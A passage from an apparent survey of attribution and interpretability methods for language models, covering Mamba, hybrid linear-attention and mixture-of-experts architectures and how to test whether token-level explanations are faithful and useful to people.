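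LATIM introduces an error by applying the SiLU to each token's contribution separately, whereas the network applies it to their sum. If "key" contributes 3 and "to" contributes −1, the true result is SiLU(2) = 1.76, but SiLU(3) + SiLU(−1) = 2.59. Wolf and colleagues' fixed multiplier avoids this error by assigning 2.64 to "key" and −0.88 to "to", which add up to 1.76. Pitorro and Treviso found that LATIM's approach had a smaller error than approximations based on slopes at zero, but the error still grew with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of a Mamba-2 model to 0.57 in the last third.

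Retraining the model without the SiLU made the division exact and hardly changed translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard scale). This result is encouraging for anyone training a new model, but an explanation of the retrained model doesn't explain the original.

### MambaLRP

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts with gradient times input and identifies three places where the total relevance changes as it passes backward through a Mamba layer. It corrects each by treating part of the computation as constant.

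- At the SiLU, the multiplier between 0 and 1 becomes a constant.
- In the memory rule, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ become constants.
- At the gate, gradient times input counts the relevance twice, so half of the product becomes a constant.

In the three-token example, an output relevance of 1.1 is then divided into 1.44 for "key", 0.16 for "to" and −0.50 for "cabinets". The token "to" gets no credit for setting $A_2$ to 0.9, even though "key" would have had little effect if $A_2$ had been lower. The same gap occurs in a transformer when attention weights are treated as constants.

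For the gate, the researchers also tested treating one of the two factors as constant, as they did elsewhere, but the equal split worked better. After the repairs, the scores for a small Mamba model added up to roughly the model's output, and biases accounted for the difference.

Pitorro and Treviso compared these methods on two tasks. In one, small models learned to copy a string of 50 tokens, so a good map should link each copied token to its source. In the other, a model translated from German to English, and the researchers compared its links with alignments made by people. The table shows results for the first generation of Mamba.

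| Method | Copying, average precision (higher is better) | Translation, alignment error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| LATIM, length | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| LATIM, closeness | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| LATIM, effect on the logit | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Hidden attention is clearly a poor guide to translation. The comparison between LATIM and MambaLRP is less clear, because the translation figures for LATIM's length and closeness versions come from the best single layer, while MambaLRP combines all layers. A lead of 0.03 therefore means little. LATIM did far better on copying, where its length version reached 0.86 on the second generation of Mamba, compared with 0.49 for hidden attention. MambaLRP covers only the first generation.

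### Models that mix two kinds of attention

Many recent models combine ordinary attention with linear attention. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes the basic version of linear attention. Each token adds the product of its key and value vectors to a single memory matrix, and a later query reads from that matrix instead of being compared with every earlier token. This operation can still be written as weights between tokens, as *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) does. The weight from "cabinets" to "key" is then the dot product of the query vector for "cabinets" and the key vector for "key", with no softmax.

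Three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 use a more elaborate version, Gated DeltaNet. Before writing a value, it subtracts what the memory already holds under that key. A later token with a similar key vector can therefore overwrite what the word "key" stored. These layers get local word order from a convolution over four tokens, as in Mamba, and don't rotate queries and keys. A method therefore has to treat position differently in different layers of the same model.

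Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) show in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that reading only the ordinary attention maps would miss part of what the network does. They gave models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. Qwen3.5-9B has 8 ordinary attention layers among its 32, and the ability to answer appeared abruptly at one of them, layer 19 (counting from zero). From the last position, 0.83 of that layer's attention went to the right pair.

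They then set the output of the three linear layers just before the ordinary attention layer to zero, which reduced its attention on the right pair from 0.83 to 0.06. In a second experiment, they inserted those layers' last-position output from a prompt about a different key, and the model gave the answer to the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. The linear layers therefore determine what the ordinary attention layer looks up. That layer's attention map shows where the information came from but not how the model selected it.

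The model still answered every question correctly when attention on the right pair fell to 0.06, because later attention layers made up for the loss. However, the gap between the logits of the right answer and an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, the same removal cut accuracy to 13%. An attention map from one layer of a mixed model is therefore weak evidence about the answer, in either direction. The task is artificial, and Zeng and colleagues did not test grammar, but a query for the subject of a sentence could arise in the same way.

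Their experiments needed no attention weights from the linear layers. Patching overwrites vectors and probing reads them, so both work on almost any network with hidden states. Backward methods need a rule for each new operation. DeltaTrace has rules for ordinary attention, Gated DeltaNet, gated feed-forward parts and RMSNorm, and applies them in a single backward pass. Liang and colleagues used it on Qwen3.5-9B to find the passages behind answers to 48 questions that require combining facts. With 30% of the text selected, DeltaTrace included every supporting fact for 96% of the questions, compared with 58% for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace returns one score per word, so it doesn't show which kind of layer carried the information.

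### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models replace each feed-forward part with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router, itself a small network, scores the experts for each token and activates only a few of them. If $g_i$ is the router's weight for expert $E_i$, and zero for those it leaves out, the output is

$$y=\sum_i g_iE_i(x)$$

Experts work on one position at a time, so methods that read or follow attention need no change, but methods that divide the feed-forward output do. They need to measure each expert's output multiplied by its router weight, just as with attention. The weight alone can mislead because, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) warn in *The Expert Strikes Back*, a selected expert may output a vector close to zero. For example, an expert with a weight of 0.7 whose output would add 0.1 to the gap between "is" and "are" contributes 0.07, while an expert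 with a weight of 0.3 whose output would add 2 contributes 0.6.

Gradients can also miss part of a word's influence when a network chooses between experts. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which normally leaves the same experts active. Replacing "key" with "keys" is a larger change and may activate different ones. In patching experiments, the analyst should record which experts were active in each run, or keep the same experts active to measure the other effects separately.

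Herbst and colleagues trained probes on single neurons in 12 models and found that neurons inside experts were more likely to represent a single concept than neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers. The difference was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. They took the best result from every expert in every layer, and this wide search may have raised the experts' scores. They also found that whole experts tend to specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

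*RouterInterp* (2026) finds the features that most affect whether the router picks an expert, then uses a language model to describe them. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) divides credit between attention and experts in models where some experts are always active. For a question about Canada's capital, it reports that the always-active experts recognise "capital" and "Canada", while the selected experts produce candidate cities and choose among them. Neither method links two words by itself, but both could help explain what happens to the number of "key" after attention has transferred it.

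### When only text comes back

Some models are available only through a service that takes in text and returns text. The analyst then has no access to attention weights, hidden states or gradients, and cannot use the methods in the preceding sections that depend on them. The analyst can only experiment on the input, for example by deleting or replacing words.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, note the cost of this approach: one run for every part of the input that the analyst removes. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 runs, plus one with nothing removed. To find out whether two words act together, the analyst also has to remove both. If $f$ is the gap between "is" and "are", the joint effect of words $i$ and $j$ is

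$$f(\text{all})-f(\text{without }i)-f(\text{without }j)+f(\text{without both})$$

The result is zero if neither word's effect depends on whether the other is present. Testing every pair takes ten extra runs for a five-word fragment, but almost half a million for 1,000 tokens.

The analyst can calculate the gap directly if the service returns probabilities for both verbs, but if it returns only text, the analyst has to run the same fragment many times and count how often each verb appears. Suppose "is" appears 320 times in 1,000 runs and "are" 10 times. The estimated gap is the logarithm of 32, about 3.5, provided the service samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. The count of 10 could easily have been 7 or 13, so the estimate is uncertain by about 0.3, and measuring small effects would take many more runs.

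Lack of access to a network's internals doesn't always make the word or pixel scores worse. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared explanations for four networks that detect faults in silicon wafers. RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records the model's confidence, scored about 0.1 on their main measure, where lower is better. The internal methods chosen to suit each network scored between 0.21 and 0.53. The measure also works by hiding parts of the picture, which may favour RISE.

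On long texts, however, methods that perturb the input can miss most of the relevant tokens. Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on passages where the answer depends on a chain of assignments, such as one variable taking its value from another. A perturbation method found 30% of the relevant tokens, while AttnLRP found 79% and DeltaTrace 88%. Perturbation seems least reliable when an answer depends on several linked pieces of text, which is also when an analyst would most want to follow the links.

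An analyst can study an open model in place of the closed one and check that both respond the same way to changes in the input. But two models can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network to reproduce another's outputs with different attention weights, so a route from "key" to "cabinets" in the open model is only a hypothesis about the closed one.

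## Judging whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to what the network computes. For example, a program could parse "the key to the cabinets" and highlight "key" as the subject without examining the network. The highlight would look right to anyone who knows English grammar, even if the network produced verbs at random.

Researchers test faithfulness mainly in two ways. In a deletion test, they remove the words an explanation ranks highest, or keep only those words, and measure the effect on the prediction. In a known-answer test, they choose sentences where one word, such as the subject of a verb, should decide the output, and check whether the explanation identifies that word.

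*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition. Scores are faithful with respect to a chosen set of changes, such as masking a token, if they predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance. The changed inputs must also be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text in training. Gradients fail this standard because they describe tiny changes while people make large ones, and deletion methods fail because they produce inputs unlike the training text. Under this definition, scores can be faithful for one kind of change and not for another. For example, they might predict the effect of removing "key" but not of changing it to "keys".

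### Whether the subject gets the credit

For their 2025 comparison, Arras and colleagues built a known-answer test from about 29,000 examples of subject-verb agreement in natural text, originally from Linzen and colleagues' data. A parser identified each verb's subject. The researchers kept only the cases where the model preferred the correct verb form, then explained the difference between that form's logit and the other form's.

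Each explanation was scored in four ways. A method might give the tokens of "the key to the cabinets" scores of 0.4, 1.2, 1.5, 0.1 and −0.8, ranking "to" first and the subject, "key", second.

| Measure | Calculation | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 if the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the subject's rank | 0.5 |
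| Relevance mass | The subject's share of all positive relevance | 0.375 |
| Per-token accuracy | Share of tokens with the expected sign: positive for the subject, zero or negative for the rest | 0.4 |

The next table gives the mean reciprocal rank for three of the six models. "Gradient" means the size of the gradient at each token.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
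| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit is clearly the best method on GPT-2 small, and AttnLRP is clearly the best on Llama. The same reversal appears in larger models. ALTI-Logit leads AttnLRP 0.85 to 0.66 on GPT-2 XL but trails it 0.56 to 0.76 on Llama 3.2 3B. Arras and colleagues can't explain this, since the two model families have mostly similar parts. A good result on GPT-2 is therefore a poor reason to trust a method on Llama. Gradient times input did no better than random scores on GPT-2 small, and only slightly better on Llama.

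The random scores do worst on BERT because its inputs are longer. Arras and colleagues mention its tokenizer as a reason for the extra length, and BERT is also the only model that sees the words after the verb, which probably adds to the difference. The figures can therefore be compared within a column but not across columns.

Which method does better also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, LRP gave the subject a slightly larger share of the positive relevance than ALTI-Logit did (0.37 against 0.34), but ranked it lower on average. Even with LRP, other words received almost two-thirds of the positive relevance. Per-token accuracy was useless because good methods often give a little positive relevance to words like "the" and "to". Random scores reached 0.50 on this measure, while ALTI-Logit reached only 0.33.

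Errors in a test's answer key can affect the scores more than the choice of method does. An earlier, similar test in the ALTI-Logit paper took the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those answers, and it scores 0.81 with the correct subjects. The labels of Arras and colleagues also contain some errors, because they come from an imperfect parser.

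A deeper problem is that the network may not have used the subject. In "this key to the cabinets", the word "this" also shows that the subject is singular, so an explanation that credits "this" may be right about the network and still score poorly on a test that accepts only the subject as correct. Abnar and Zuidema describe a clearer case. Their model chose the wrong verb number after a fragment of the form "here the [plural noun] differ in that the female", where the subject of the missing verb is "female". Rollout and flow both gave high scores to the earlier plural noun, and when the researchers made that noun singular, the model's answer flipped. The high scores were therefore right about a word that affected the answer, but the test would count them as a failure.

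Arras and colleagues avoid such cases by leaving out wrong predictions. But a network can also predict the right verb form by relying on the wrong noun, if both nouns have the same number. And the imaginary program that only highlights subjects would get a perfect reciprocal rank on every sentence, because the answer key comes from the same kind of parser. A known-answer test therefore partly measures plausibility. An analyst can strengthen it by changing the subject's number in each sentence and keeping only the sentences where the model's verb changes too. Arras and colleagues suggest using artificial tasks, which give more control over shortcuts, or networks whose workings are known in advance.

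### Removing words and keeping words

A deletion test can judge an explanation without a known correct one to compare it with. When Jantsch and colleagues tested Layer-wise Target Propagation on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 2026, they erased more and more tokens by setting the token embeddings to zero. Disruption is the average probability of the right next token after erasing the highest-ranked tokens, and should be low. Recovery is the average probability after erasing all the other tokens instead, and should be high. The total score is recovery minus disruption.

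The test covered short factual statements (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb). For SQuAD and IMDb, it erased tokens in the passage or review and left the rest of the prompt intact.

| Method | Facts | Passages | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
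| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |

The people who ran the comparison also developed the winning method, and they left out AttnLRP, the best method on Llama in the agreement test. The win also looks narrower when erasure and recovery are scored separately. On facts, erasing the top tokens of last-layer attention did slightly more damage than erasing those of the new method, leaving an average probability of 5.3% against 5.8%. On passages, averaged attention was slightly ahead on erasure. The new method's lead on these two tasks comes from recovery, where its top tokens preserved more of the answer by themselves (33.9% against 24.8% for last-layer attention on facts). So attention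 was about as good at finding words whose loss hurts the prediction, but worse at finding a set of words sufficient to produce it.

The film reviews are a hard test for any ranking because many words in a review express the same opinion, so erasing tokens in random order still left the right answer with an average probability of 84%. DePass has a negative total because keeping its top tokens preserved the answer less well than keeping random ones.

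The new method also does not perform best on every model. On Qwen3 4B, DePass beat it on facts, 20.5 to 15.8. On Llama 2 7B, averaged attention beat it on film reviews, 31.9 to 26.3. Each result comes from a single run.

### Why plain attention beat rollout

In the 2020 experiment on verb number, rollout agreed much better with blank-out than last-layer attention did. In 2026, plain attention did much better than rollout, and on factual statements rollout did worse than a random ranking in all six models Jantsch and colleagues tested.

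Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer model without a causal mask. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a causal mask, so rollout on Llama should shift weight towards the first token.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, break rollout into parts in a way that shows why depth matters. With two layers and the usual equal split, the product is

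$$\left(\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 W_2\right)\left(\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 W_1\right)=\tfrac14\left(I+W_1+W_2+W_2W_1\right)$$

The term $I$ covers the route that uses only residual connections, $W_1$ and $W_2$ cover the routes with one attention step, and $W_2W_1$ covers the route with two. In a network with $L$ layers, routes with exactly $k$ attention steps make up $\binom{L}{k}/2^L$ of the total. One-step routes make up 9% of the total with six layers, but less than a hundred-millionth with 32 layers, where the typical route has 16 attention steps. At every step, some of the weight goes to an attention sink, and weight that reaches the first token can't leave it.

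Liang, Zhong and colleagues drew rollout maps for Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. Nearly all the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, called sinks, such as the special token that opens the text, and the maps for different texts looked alike. The one-step part of rollout, which is the average of the layers' attention maps, had the weakest sinks. This may be why averaged attention did so well in the 2026 comparison.

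They also trained an image classifier on maps from other models to recognise which text a map came from, then tested it on maps from Qwen2 1.5B. It was right for 28% of the rollout maps, compared with 53% for the one-step part and 77% for the three-step part. Its accuracy also depends on how similar the models' maps are, so it isn't a pure measure of how much a map reveals about its text.

In the factual test, Jantsch and colleagues never erased special tokens, so the opening token could not rank first. But if that token absorbs almost all the weight, the ranking of the real words depends on the small amounts left over. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured residual shares that correct much of the drift across positions, but the 2026 comparison used ordinary rollout.

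*AtMan* (2023) had already reported poor results for rollout in a left-to-right model. On SQuAD, rollout had an average precision of 23.1 and a recall of 53.4, compared with 73.7 and 93.4 for AtMan's own method, which alters attention and measures how the output changes. On images, the highest rollout scores were concentrated on the last two patches, possibly because of the causal mask. Those patches are at the opposite end of the sequence from the first token, so the distortion seems to depend on how the analyst collects the weights.

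Two more differences may have contributed. In the 2020 model, raw attention was almost uniform above the third layer, so last-layer attention was easy to beat. Blank-out also removes one word at a time, whereas the 2026 test erases groups of words. No experiment has separated these causes, but depth and the mask seem the most likely because the rollout maps closely match the predicted drift. Rollout still has some value on such models, since on passages it scored far above the random ranking, though less than half as much as either version of plain attention.

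### Erased words make strange inputs

Deleting "key" can leave a phrase so odd that the oddness itself disturbs the network, and replacing words with zeros produces even odder input. The problem is worse in recovery tests because they start with only one or two words in place. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they kept zeros so that their results would be comparable with earlier work.

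Deletion can also have too little effect. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes tests that remove whole sentences from a prompt and compare the new output with the old. For biographies, removing the important sentences did limited damage, whichever method chose them, because a model can write plausible text from memory. A sentence may therefore have influenced the original output even if removing it changes little. Methods that match words between prompt and output did better when the outputs were compared by text similarity, because these methods select sentences that share words with the output.

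### Methods that keep different amounts of text

To make deletion gentler, some researchers erase words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. If "key" has a score of 0.9 and "to" has 0.2, a sufficiency test keeps "key" in 90% of runs and "to" in 20%. A comprehensiveness test erases them at those rates instead. These tests use the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but the sufficiency test keeps more of the text when a method gives every word a high score.

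*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, value zeroing kept an average of 8 words and random scores kept 80. Random scores then reached 0.132 in the sufficiency test, ahead of every established method. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

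In their January 2026 proposal, they raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average chance of keeping a word equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. Suppose one method scores the five tokens of the running example 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, so it keeps 1.5 tokens on average. Another scores them 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, so it keeps 3.5. Raising the second method's scores to the power of about 3.7 lowers its average to 1.5 tokens without changing the order of the scores. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and average the results.

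Controlling for the amount of text shrinks most of the differences. On Llama, the average sufficiency scores of eight methods were between 0.46 and 0.51, compared with 0.43 for random scores. For comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM scored highest, at 0.92, but raw attention, value zeroing and one other method fell slightly below the 0.78 of random scores. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether models need that much context to do the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

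Grad-ELLM had an advantage in this comparison. It combines scores from several layers, and Huang and Chan chose how many layers to use for each model and dataset with the same measures they used to rank the methods. They ran most of the other methods with default settings.

Value zeroing had been below random scores for comprehensiveness on Llama, but it came first when the tests were repeated with the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. The changed test suits value zeroing because that method also holds attention fixed.

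The proposal still replaces embeddings with zeros, so the inputs are no more natural than before. The original fault also doesn't affect every deletion test. For example, Jantsch and colleagues erased the same number of tokens for each method, which is fair but ignores the sizes of the scores.

### A score per word does not test a link

Suppose two methods assign the same score to every input word, including 2.8 to "key". One attributes the 2.8 to a direct link from "key" to "cabinets", and the other to a route through "to". Both methods would get the same result on every test described so far, because each test uses only the scores of the input words.

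This matters because some explanations consist mainly of links. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that joins the steps of a model's written reasoning in a graph. Scores computed with the graph beat the same scores without it in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by an average of 11%. But the comparisons changed the prompt and measured the response, so they are good evidence that the graph improves the scores for words in the prompt, and little evidence about whether any particular link in the graph is real.

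Arras and colleagues tested only input words because it is easy to say which word should matter and much harder to say which hidden state should. To judge explanations of links and internal parts, the analyst has to compare them with interventions inside the network, such as patching. Jantsch and colleagues did this for 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their scores and the patching results shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to about 900 heads that had hardly any effect and so no meaningful order. This comparison is good support for using the scores to shortlist heads, but it tests heads one at a time and not the links between them.

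### Whether explanations help people

An explanation may be faithful and still be of no use to its reader. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumorn and Toni, 2019) tested nine methods, including LRP and two that chose text at random, on convolutional networks, which detect short phrases. Almost 500 people took part, and their answers were scored from −1 (confident and wrong) to 1 (confident and right).

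In one task, participants saw the evidence that two networks had used for the same prediction and had to pick the better network. On product reviews, one network was clearly worse, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.81 against the other's 0.90. The best explanation method scored 0.07, not significantly better than the 0.02 for random words. On scientific abstracts, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did somewhat better when it highlighted phrases instead of single words, scoring 0.12.

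In another task, participants saw only three pieces of evidence and guessed the network's answer. LIME did best, scoring about 0.7 on both kinds of text. On abstracts, single words chosen by LRP scored 0.26, slightly less than random phrases at 0.29. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend showing LRP's selected words with their context. Words that people associate with the right category do well on this task, so it measures plausibility at least as much as faithfulness. Participants also tended to trust the network with more highlighted text, and some rated a method lower because its phrases crossed sentence boundaries.

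Predicting what a model will do is a stricter test of understanding. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants either predict the model's output for a new input, or see one output with its explanation and predict the output after the input is changed. The study collected more than 2,100 responses on five explanation methods for text and tables. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

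"Evaluating Explanations" reports a similar experiment with film reviews. Each participant saw 60 reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and guessed the model's verdict on the other 20. Participants were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME explanations, 69% after attention and 75% after random highlights. These results give no sign that participants learned anything from the LIME or attention explanations, but they also don't show that random highlights are better.

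The experiments may fail to show a benefit because participants see only forty fixed examples, which give them little chance to test a guess about the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) therefore lets participants edit the text and watch how the prediction and explanation change, which is much closer to how an analyst works.

However, better highlights might not be enough. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested highlights that included an artificial "oracle" explanation, which pointed strongly to the right answer, and found insufficient evidence that any of them helped people choose between models or complete the study's other task. Some explanations did help participants describe a model's behaviour, but their decisions about individual examples did not improve.

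Judging faithfulness is hard partly because people misread highlights. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people highlights that directly indicated how important each word was to a model, then asked them how important each word was. Irrelevant features, such as word length, still affected the answers. Adjusting the colours to counter these effects reduced some of the distortion, and the researchers also tried bar charts as an alternative. Highlights can also increase people's trust in a prediction even when the highlighted words are random, according to an experiment cited in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020).

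Most of this evidence concerns crowdworkers and other people who didn't build the model. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability research on language, found that people outside language technology are less interested in a model's internal parts than its developers are. Developers are also the people who can follow up an explanation by patching a head or blocking a link. No participant in these experiments saw a route through a network's layers, so the results don't settle whether seeing one would help a developer find out why a model wrote "are" after "the key to the cabinets".
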